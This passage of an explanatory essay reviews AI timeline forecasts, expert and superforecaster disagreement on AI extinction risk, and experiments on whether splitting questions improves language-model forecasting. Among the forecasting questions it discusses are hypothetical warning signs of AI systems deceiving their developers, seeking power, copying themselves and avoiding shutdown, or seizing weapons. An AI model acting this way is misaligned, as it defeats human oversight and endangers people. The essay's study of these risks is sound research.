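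Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. One of their methods kept the existing model and discarded every simulated future in which the speed-up in November 2026 didn't match METR's estimate. The median date in the remaining futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implied slower growth between the two months than in most of those futures.

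Discarding runs in this way is a correct use of conditional probability if the model's equations are right. But the model gave the November result less than a 4% chance, which is also a reason to doubt the equations. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of the model beforehand, and her alternative gave the result a 30% chance. If the model gave it 4%, her confidence in the model should fall to about 35%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. They also tried several simple extrapolations without the full model, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Mistakes in the equations affect these extrapolations less, but most use the same few months of data from one company.

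Others think the update is too large. Tadepalli (2026), who had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that they concern only the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Model treats getting from there to AI that beats top experts at everything as one more stage of research. Sceptics think this step needs data from other fields, which may be slow to collect. METR's report can't settle this disagreement. Lifland and colleagues nonetheless give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

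Outsiders also can't test this input for themselves. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts of the evidence as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

### The record so far

None of these forecasts has reached its final date, but the scenario in *AI 2027* made many predictions about 2025 and 2026. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%, and by August the project's estimate was 70 to 90%. They were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they averaged the predictions. On the February data, the median of the individual predictions was 84%, while averaging by category gave 58 to 66%.

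The accuracy of the forecast for time horizons depends on which version one grades. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph that the public saw. Critics who use the graph and supporters who use the model can therefore both claim that the data support them.

*AI 2027* and a separate survey of direct forecasters both overestimated short-term progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. The survey's respondents expected 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. The scenario did better on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for OpenAI when the real figure was about $20 billion, while the survey's respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined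 revenue by about half. Two or three questions are too few to establish which method is better. They also cover only trends that were already under way, which neither group needed a model of AI automating research to forecast.

Expert panels' long-range dates have been no steadier than the models'. In the 2023 survey of AI academics mentioned at the beginning, the median date for one definition of human-level AI was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. Lifland's median for automated coding moved from 2030 to early 2032 and back to mid-2030 within a year, though the milestone changed slightly. Seven months later, he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027.

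Lifland's forecasts allow a small comparison between a model's output and his judgment of the model. In April 2025 his preferred method gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030 because he distrusted the model. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate. He again set his forecast later than the new model's output, but by less, because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more carefully. Three months later, METR's report from Anthropic suggested that the new model had predicted progress that was too slow.

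## Question trees and the search for what forecasters disagree about

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same model and published their inputs, yet part of their disagreement remained unexplained. Comparing parts can show where two people differ, as it did with Carlsmith's premises, but only if the parts matter to both of them. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for such parts of the AI risk debate in two projects. In one, its researchers interviewed experts about what would change their minds. In the other, they brought together people with very different estimates and had them search for why they disagreed.

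### Building trees from interviews

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts, mostly in AI risk, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as the population falling below 5,000. The interviewer then asked which event by an early date, often 2030, would raise this probability the most. The interviewee had to consider the event at least 10% likely.

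After some brainstorming, the interviewee picked the best candidate event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. They then did the same for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, to trace a path of increasingly strong warning signs. The resulting conditional tree branches on whether each event happens and shows the probability of extinction at the end of each branch. Unlike the stages in Carlsmith's chain, these events aren't required for extinction. They are evidence about the risk but don't have to cause it.

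Staff at the institute turned the ideas into 75 questions, most of them with exact conditions, and this sometimes changed the meaning. One expert had described AI locking many people out of control over their own lives, followed by an inadequate response. The final question requires only that at least one of five events happen by 2030, and it leaves out the inadequate response. One of the five is AI systems restricting access to all or part of the internet for more than 10% of a country's people for three months. A government that used AI to block a popular website might meet that condition, though this is very different from what the expert feared.

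### How much an answer is worth

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. Let $U$ be extinction and $C$ the event in the question. She gives $P(U)$, $P(C)$ and $P(U \mid C)$, and the remaining probability follows from these:

$$P(U \mid \text{not } C) = \frac{P(U) - P(C)\,P(U \mid C)}{1 - P(C)}$$

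The size of a change from an old probability $p$ to a new one $q$ is

$$D(q, p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is the improvement in her logarithmic score that she should expect from the change, if $q$ is the right probability given what she has learned. The value of information weights the two possible changes by how likely they are:

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C), P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C), P(U)\big)$$

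Finally, the researchers divided this by the most she could learn, which is the value of being told whether $U$ itself will happen:

$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p), \quad \text{where } p = P(U)$$

The result is the share of her uncertainty about extinction that she expects the answer to remove.

In an invented example, a forecaster puts the risk at 10%. She sees a 20% chance that a leading AI system will be caught deceiving its developers, and she would raise her estimate to 30% if that happened. If no system is caught, her estimate has to fall to 5%. The sizes of these two changes are 0.154 and 0.017, so the value of information is $0.2 \times 0.154 + 0.8 \times 0.017$, or about 0.044. The maximum value of information for someone at 10% is 0.325, so the question would remove about 14% of her uncertainty. The table compares this question with two others.

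| Event | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI caught deceiving its developers | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| AI seizes a country's weapons | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| AI revenue keeps growing fast | 50% | 12% | 8% | 0.7% |

The seizure of weapons would nearly convince her that extinction is coming, but she expects to learn little from the question because the answer is almost certainly no.

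These calculations need consistent probabilities, and McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often struggled to give them. The usual mistake was the conjunction error described earlier, which the survey prompted forecasters to correct.

### Comparing the trees with popular questions

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and their quick answers helped the researchers choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each question in a longer survey. In the end, the researchers could compare 13 questions from the trees with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

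Nine of the 13 questions from the trees scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Some of this advantage comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked most of the tree questions for their high scores in the first round, but picked the others for their popularity. People don't write questions for forecasting websites to learn about extinction. The one-minute round was also a poor filter, since the question with the highest score had failed that round and the researchers added it back later.

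With eight people, one unusual answer can strongly affect the results. The top question for 2030 was about AI restricting people's access to the internet, money, votes, travel, jobs or housing. It ranked first because of a superforecaster who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Her score was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without her answer, the trees' advantage for 2030 would fall from nine times to about six.

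More fundamentally, these scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may have little to do with accuracy. A forecaster with a mistaken theory of AI risk would give a high score to an event that has no bearing on the risk. She may also react differently to the event than she predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the same people again once the 2030 questions have resolved, which would test whether they change their minds as predicted.

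The researchers also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, each of whom answered only some of the questions. On average they put the risk of extinction at 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The next table shows the share of uncertainty that each group expected some of the questions to remove.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response barely reduces the risk of a repeat (2050) | 6.3% | not asked |
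| AI restricts many people's access to money, votes, travel or other essentials (2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI that has sought power (2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Biologists think a cheap extinction-level pathogen is feasible (2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Nobody has built an aligned AGI (2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The last question is whether anybody will have built an aligned AGI by 2070. If nobody has, the experts' estimates of the risk would rise by half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken this outcome to mean that no AGI existed at all. Two people could therefore agree on its probability but draw opposite conclusions from it, and their overall estimates would not show the disagreement.

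The experts also expected to learn far more from the questions for 2050 to 2070, which had an average score of 5.9%, than from those for 2030, which averaged 0.6%. If they are right, little of the evidence that would change their minds will appear in the next few years.

### What has become of the questions

None of the 13 tree questions has a deadline before 2030, although some could resolve as "yes" sooner. In August 2024, the institute posted four of them online, along with the question about extinction, in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* series (2024). One of the four is about whether an AI system will be shut down after seeking power. The superforecasters had given this a 38% chance and the experts 54%. The forecast for Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* was 70% in October 2024, and Manifold's version of the question was still open in May 2025, at 66%.

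Under this wording, the question could fairly easily resolve "yes." A company would only have to try to disable a model that cost at least $5 million after the model had hacked something or opened a bank account by itself. A superforecaster who had pictured something more dramatic would have to decide whether such a case still justified the change she had promised.

Only 12 people had answered the Metaculus version by October 2024. The popular questions in the comparison had attracted hundreds, though most had been open longer. McCaslin and colleagues had suspected that complicated questions would be less fun to forecast. Even an informative question is of little use to policymakers if very few people answer it.

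The question with the earliest deadline in the full set of 75 is due in 2026, and the superforecasters' longer survey didn't include it. For a "yes", two of three things must happen: journals in the top half by impact factor (roughly, citations per article) publish three review articles written entirely by AI, three apps written entirely by AI are in commercial use, and over 70% of the authors of highly cited mechanical engineering papers say they couldn't do their current research without AI. Somebody would have to survey those authors and decide what "entirely" means, so even a question with a near deadline may not get a clear answer.

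Judging a broad future by measurable indicators is an older idea than these trees. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published *Future Indices*, which proposed breaking scenarios into indicators for a crowd to forecast on the center's website, Foretell. The website later moved to the University of Maryland, where it was renamed INFER, and then to the RAND Corporation. A forecast of an indicator shows where the indicator is heading, but a policymaker also needs to know how much the indicator should change her view of the scenario. Conditional trees include a numerical estimate of that effect, which is itself a judgment.

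### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked directly for the source of the disagreement (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). They ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to understand each other and to identify evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were AI safety researchers or other well-informed people who were worried about AI.

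The two groups argued on a private forum and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
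| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence came mostly from outside the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were becoming more attentive to AI risk. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began.

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. One of the strongest was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments had not persuaded the sceptics, but such a finding would raise their estimates. If years of further progress passed without one, the worried group would be somewhat reassured.

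The researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap for the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability, which people often argue about, were weaker cruxes. The best questions for the worried group mostly concerned alignment research, while those for the sceptics concerned lethal technologies and harmful behaviour by AI, so evidence that changed one group's forecasts would often not change the other's.

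### Why one answer closes so little of the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if a single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. For example, a worried forecaster might put the risk at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, while both give a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, their estimates would rise to 40% and 3%. If it doesn't, they would fall to 21.25% and 0.5%. The gap between them would then be either 37 or 20.75 points, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 24 points, the same as the gap today.

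This holds for any event to which both give the same probability $p$, as long as the worried forecaster's estimate stays the higher one. Let $a$ and $b$ be their present estimates, with the subscript 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$p(a_1 - b_1) + (1-p)(a_0 - b_0) = a - b$$

A forecaster's two possible future estimates must average to her present one, because otherwise she should change her estimate now.

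A crux can be expected to narrow the gap between two forecasters only if they disagree about whether the event will happen. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a warning sign a 60% chance, and would move their forecast of the final outcome to 30% if it appears and 17.5% if it doesn't. A sceptic gives the sign a 10% chance and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap between them will be 24.5 points if the sign appears and 17 if it doesn't. If the sign has a 35% chance of appearing, midway between their estimates, the expected gap is about 20 points, down from 24. The gap is expected to shrink because the sign tests a short-term disagreement.

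Several cruxes together might have a larger effect, but nobody can add up their effects without knowing how the cruxes are related, which the institute says it didn't measure. For example, an AI that can copy itself is more likely to pass other tests of dangerous ability, so forecasters would learn less from a second positive result than from the first.

### When people agree on the parts but not on the whole

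Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that misunderstanding between the two groups caused the gap. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. On the questions the researchers examined, different expectations about the years to 2030 didn't explain most of the gap either.

Differences about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. The median probability that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But the median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the worried group. Their estimates of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or wellbeing, were much closer, at 30% and 40%. Much of the disagreement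 about 2100 is therefore about how long major changes take after AI becomes very capable, which a list of premises without dates could miss.

The researchers also found differences that went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a guide to the future, so adding another premise to such an argument won't persuade them.

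A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the worried group began its account of its own position by saying that survival requires many things to go right, a point the sceptics left out when they summarised that position. Soares and Carlsmith had the same dispute over whether catastrophe or survival should be modelled as a chain of required steps. Another reader suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to explain it step by step, while their opponents can simply point to the historical record. A third replied that such explanations are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records should count heavily against an explanation.

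The conditional trees show that superforecasters and experts can remain far apart even after dramatic evidence. In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four warning signs, including AI killing over a million people and developers shutting down an AI that had sought power. If all four happened, their average estimate of the risk of extinction would rise from about 0.9% to about 10%. That is still below the 17% the experts had given without assuming any of the four.

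If two forecasters agree on the parts but disagree about the whole, they should compare what each would conclude if those parts came true, and by when. They can write down these conditional estimates before the outcomes are known, so that neither can later deny having said they would change their forecast.

Forecasters may also find that they don't need to agree. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance. The two groups' median forecasts for a disaster on that scale were close to those numbers, at 1% and 32%. Responding in the same way is reasonable for precautions with few downsides, such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. But halting AI development for years would have large downsides, so the difference between 1% and 32% could well decide whether it was worth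 doing.

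## AI forecasters that split a question before answering

Testing whether splitting questions improves accuracy takes hundreds of scored forecasts, which people are slow to produce. A language model can answer hundreds of questions in a day, once directly and once in parts. It also has no access to its earlier answers unless someone supplies them. Researchers can therefore ask it the same question repeatedly to measure its random error, something Ravinder and colleagues had to treat as a thought experiment in people.

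Researchers can test AI forecasters without waiting for outcomes. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a test in which the model answers each question as of a past date, when the outcome was still unknown, and can search only material published by then. The model may still have learned the outcome in training, so the date has to fall after the training data of every tested model ends.

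### Telling a model to split the question

The easiest way to test splitting a question is to add an instruction to the prompt. In an early test, *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), breaking the problem into parts gave a worse Brier score than a single basic prompt. So did every other strategy tested, including looking at base rates and reading news.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a larger, preregistered test in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions that closed in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. They compared a control prompt, which was a plain request for a probability, with 37 prompts that changed or added something. The models had no access to news, so splitting a question could help only by making better use of information from their training.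 The table shows three prompts that involve splitting and three others for comparison.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 points |
| Time Decomposition | −0.008 | 16.2 points |
| Event Decomposition | +0.007 | 16.7 points |
| Fermi Estimate | +0.008 | 17.2 points |
| Chain of Thought (reason step by step) | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
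| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |

Only the Bayesian prompt made a statistically significant difference in this study, and it made the forecasts worse. The test could have missed a small benefit from splitting. A simpler analysis in the same study implies a 95% range for Event Decomposition's effect of about 0.011 better to about 0.015 worse. That range is probably too narrow, because all four models answered the same 100 questions.

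All three splitting prompts moved the forecasts further from 50%, with no clear gain in accuracy. A reader might assume that the more confident forecasts were better informed. But confidence alone wasn't the problem, because step-by-step reasoning moved the forecasts just as far and the scores were, if anything, slightly better.

In a second study with six models, Schoenegger and colleagues tried a prompt that superforecasters had written for an earlier project. The model first gives the odds of the event, then lists two or three related statements, gives new odds supposing that each is true, and gives a final answer. This prompt significantly worsened the Brier score, by 0.023. The procedure omits the probability of each statement and the odds of the event if that statement is false, so the model can't calculate the weighted average that the rules of probability require. Forecasts with this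 prompt averaged 50%, while the models' overall averages were between about 41% and 45%. If the models mostly chose statements that favoured the event, supposing them true may have raised the forecasts, as unpacking one side of a question can.

Two of the six models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. Their "direct" forecasts may already involve some splitting, which makes the control group less reliable.

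The wording of a prompt can also matter more than the strategy. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) compared five simple requests for a forecast on 200 questions. The average Brier score across 14 models ranged from 0.246 to 0.279 depending on the request, a difference several times larger than the estimated effect of any of the three splitting prompts. A test of one instruction to split a question is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of it.

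### Researching each part

Splitting a question has looked more useful when each part gets its own research. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* at FutureSearch, which supplied estimates for the model behind *AI 2027*. They used 500 questions picked at random from 1,499 that their system had written about events in late 2025, such as drug approvals and court cases.

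For the direct forecasts, GPT-5 searched the web for evidence on each question, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results and gave a probability. For the split forecasts, an AI agent also wrote three to five sub-questions meant to help forecast the main one. For example, one of the 500 questions might be whether the US drug regulator would approve an eye treatment by the end of the year. Useful sub-questions (these are invented) would be whether the regulator had set a date for its decision and whether the company had answered earlier objections. GPT-5 researched and forecast each sub-question, and Gemini 3 Pro received all of this along with the original research before giving its final probability.

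| Measure | Direct | With sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Ability to separate events that happened from those that didn't (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 |

Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant in their summary, but their evidence falls short of the usual 0.05 standard. They used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and compares the two scores each time. The split forecasts scored better in 94.4% of 10,000 draws. This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.056 if we test only for an improvement, and about 0.11 if we test for a difference in either direction. The implied 95% range runs from a loss of about 0.002 to an improvement of about 0.020, so a benefit is likely but not established.

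Repeating the experiment on all 1,499 questions would probably show whether the whole package helps. If the true improvement is 0.009, a sample of that size would have about an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

The improvement came entirely from calibration. With sub-questions, Gemini 3 Pro's probabilities matched the actual frequencies better, but it was slightly worse at telling which events would happen. Across the full set of questions, the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. The sub-questions may have helped mainly by lowering forecasts that were too high, which a simple correction based on past results could also do. The role of calibration is less certain than the overall score, because the 500-question sample may have exaggerated the change in calibration. Without sub-questions, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration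 error was 0.013 on the full set, half its error on the sample.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of splitting from the effects of other changes made alongside it. The split forecasts used several extra rounds of research. GPT-5 did most of this research two days after the original round, and some of it up to six days after, so it may have found newer evidence. GPT-5 also made its own forecasts, which gave Gemini 3 Pro something like a second opinion, and a second opinion often improves a forecast with or without splitting.

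These are not flaws in the experiment Bosse and colleagues set out to run, which tested whether extra effort improves forecasts on their questions. The result suggests that it does. A test of splitting would need a control in which GPT-5 did the same amount of extra research on the main question, on the same day, and also gave its own forecast. The remaining difference would presumably be smaller than 0.009 and so harder to detect. If it were half as large, researchers would need about four times as many questions, or roughly 6,000.

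### Letting a formula combine the parts

Gemini 3 Pro could give any weight to a sub-question's forecast, such as a 70% chance of a "yes", and never had to multiply the probabilities together. The experiment therefore tested splitting as a way to plan research, which is close to how Flack approached the question about Arafat. It did not test the chains of probabilities that critics object to.

*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a system that turns research papers into forecasting questions and breaks the most important ones into four components, with a formula for combining them. A language model researches and forecasts each component, then compares the calculated result with a direct estimate and chooses a final probability. The calculated results sometimes differed substantially from the other estimates, often because the components depended on each other in ways that the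 formula missed. The final forecasts typically fell in between.

Hillebrandt describes this last step as correcting the differences, but the paper gives no scored outcomes, and a compromise between two estimates could just as easily move a good forecast towards a bad one. Only 16 questions were fully forecast, and only some of those were broken into components, so even complete results would provide little evidence about accuracy.

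*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar formulas to the evidence without splitting the question. A language model reads documents and extracts claims that one thing causes, enables or prevents another, and the method joins these claims into a graph. It gives each link a strength, which it reduces if the evidence is old and only remotely connected to the question. It then multiplies the strengths along each chain of causes, as a forecaster multiplies probabilities along a chain of conditions, and combines the separate chains with the formula for alternative routes.

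CHAIN discards chains that share too many links with a stronger one before combining the rest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three chains each have a strength of 0.3 and nothing points the other way. If they are treated as independent, their combined strength is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 0.66, which CHAIN's formula turns into a probability of 83%. If all three come from one news story, the combined strength should be 0.3 and the probability 65%. CHAIN then averages the graph's probability with the language model's own forecast, giving the graph more weight when the evidence is plentiful and less one-sided.

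Liu and colleagues compared CHAIN with 13 other methods, including direct questioning, step-by-step reasoning, six ways of retrieving documents, and five ways of adjusting a finished probability. The next table gives averages over four sets of questions, with calibration error in percentage points.

| Model | Calibration error: direct / best rival / CHAIN | Brier score: direct / best rival / CHAIN |
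|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7 / 15.0 / 10.2 | 0.269 / 0.244 / 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.7 / 13.8 / 9.7 | 0.254 / 0.228 / 0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.3 / 13.6 / 10.5 | 0.244 / 0.212 / 0.179 |

These are large gains, but from a very low base. When asked directly, two of the three models did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. All three models are old by 2026 standards, and stronger ones leave less room for improvement. On four more question sets, chosen to differ from the first four, CHAIN's lead over the next-best method fell from 0.056 to 0.017 with GPT-4o-mini and from 0.043 to 0.009 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The main results come without margins of error, and the accuracy figures are consistent with only 128 questions per set.

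The comparison does show that more evidence doesn't always improve forecasts. With GPT-4o-mini, all six document-retrieval methods had worse average Brier scores than asking the model directly. So we can't assume that extra research alone would have produced the improvement at FutureSearch, although GPT-5 is far better at research than these older systems.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of CHAIN one at a time. Without the alternative-routes step, DeepSeek-V3 kept about 80% of its improvement over direct forecasting on Metaculus questions. Much of the benefit on these questions therefore seems to come from something else, perhaps giving the model well-organised evidence to read.

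### Whether the sub-questions are the ones that matter

Splitting a forecast helps only if the sub-questions are well chosen. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models choose them. The researchers gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to ten news articles on each. For each question, the model had to propose one crux, a yes-or-no question that would be settled within a given 30-day period. Another model later worked out when and how each crux was settled, and the researchers compared the market price in the 24 hours before and after.

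The score is the value of information that McCaslin and colleagues used for conditional trees, but measured in bits and based on how the market actually reacted instead of people's guesses about how they would react.

| Source of the crux | Average score (bits) | Equivalent move from a price of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model | 0.016 | to about 57% |
| A moment chosen at random | 0.007 | to about 55% |
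| The biggest move in the period, found in hindsight | 0.129 | to about 71% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing, with scores of 0.014 and 0.013. The other five models didn't reliably beat it. No forecaster could match the hindsight figure, because some large price moves are noise or surprises. But the best model's lead over random timing is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because there was no correction for testing eight models.

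Small differences in wording could greatly change a crux's score. One main question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed asking whether they would arrest and charge one. When the police arrested two suspects, the market moved by 0.135 bits. Formal charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and the market moved by 0.002 bits. Claude's crux therefore scored nearly 70 times as high as DeepSeek's.

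Dai and colleagues also gave three other models the cruxes together with their actual answers. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the models' average Brier score on the main questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176. The researchers point out that this test is deliberately unrealistic, because a real forecaster has to forecast the cruxes too. She should therefore expect a smaller gain from each one. If she learns nothing new while forecasting them, she can gain only by correcting inconsistencies in her own beliefs.

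*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the questions a model names in advance are the ones its forecasts depend on. It defines a crux as a factual question on which repeated forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. The study used 15 events from Metaculus, with about 30 forecasts of each, and 59 games from an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts of each. Each event forecast involved its own web search, while the game forecasts all drew on the same small set of scouting reports.

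The researchers first had a model predict the cruxes without seeing any forecasts. Then they had a model compare pairs of finished forecasts and list the facts on which they differed. They took up to 25 cruxes from each list, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted the groups with cruxes from both lists. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and counted again.

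| Source | Groups with cruxes from both lists | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 15 Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

For one game, the model predicted that the forecasts would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive. One actual disagreement was about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

An overlap below the shuffled baseline doesn't mean the model did worse than guessing. Shuffling shows how much the lists would overlap if both came from the same source, so any consistent difference between them lowers the overlap. The baseline is still a realistic standard. When Reber and colleagues split the basketball disagreements into two halves, the halves overlapped 3.4 times as much as the predicted and actual lists did. Asking for more specific predictions narrowed the gap to the baseline by about a third,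 but only because the baseline fell. The result held, at least in direction, for three other model families.

The predictions came from only a few models. For the Metaculus events, the predicting model was given only the text of the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. This difference can't explain the basketball result, because there the model was given every scouting report. But each basketball forecast used only one of the three reports on each team, so some disagreements may have arisen because a fact appeared in one report and not another.

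A fact can also be decisive without being a crux in this sense. If every forecast assumes that an airline has enough cash to survive, the forecasts will never disagree about its cash position, even though a shortage would completely change the answer. The study also counts every crux equally, so missing a detail about turnovers lowers the overlap as much as missing a fact that would have reversed the forecast. A model's stated sub-questions may therefore still be worth researching, and *CruxBench* suggests that the best ones are.

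The finding is a bigger problem for transparency. If an AI forecaster publishes five sub-questions and a probability, those five may not explain why another run of the same model would give a different probability. A reader would learn more by running the forecast several times and comparing the reasoning. Even then, she may not find every source of disagreement, since the number of distinct disagreements about the basketball games was still rising after nine forecasts.

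### From language models to people and distant questions

None of these experiments tests the effect of splitting a question while holding research, time and the number of opinions equal. Schoenegger and colleagues came closest with a test of prompts in which the models gathered no new evidence, and they found no clear benefit from splitting. The most promising result came with several extra rounds of research. These results fit the idea that splitting helps mainly by showing a forecaster what to look up, but the two studies used different models and questions, so comparing them doesn't test that idea directly.

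The results may not carry over to people. A language model doesn't get tired after the fourth sub-question, as a person might. Splitting a question may also help a person remember something relevant that she would otherwise have missed, whereas a model can already draw on a great many facts. Like the models, the students tested by Kleinmuntz and colleagues seem to have gained partly from better calibrated, less extreme probabilities.

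Long-range AI questions are harder. All the questions at FutureSearch closed within about ten weeks of the research, and *CruxBench* considered only cruxes settled within a month. Over such periods, a search can often find a scheduled vote or court date that nearly answers a sub-question, but a search won't find a comparable fact about who will control AI systems in 2045.

Setting questions in the past doesn't solve this, because they must be set after the model's training data ends and their outcomes must already be known. If a model's training data ends in August 2025, nobody can score its five-year forecasts until August 2030, when the model will be long out of date.

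Researchers could still use language models to study how the list of parts affects a long-range forecast without knowing the outcome. They could have the same model work through Carlsmith's argument hundreds of times each with six premises, with three premises, and with a list of conditions for survival. If the overall estimates differed between versions by more than the ordinary variation between runs, the difference would have to come from the list and its wording, because the model would be the same.
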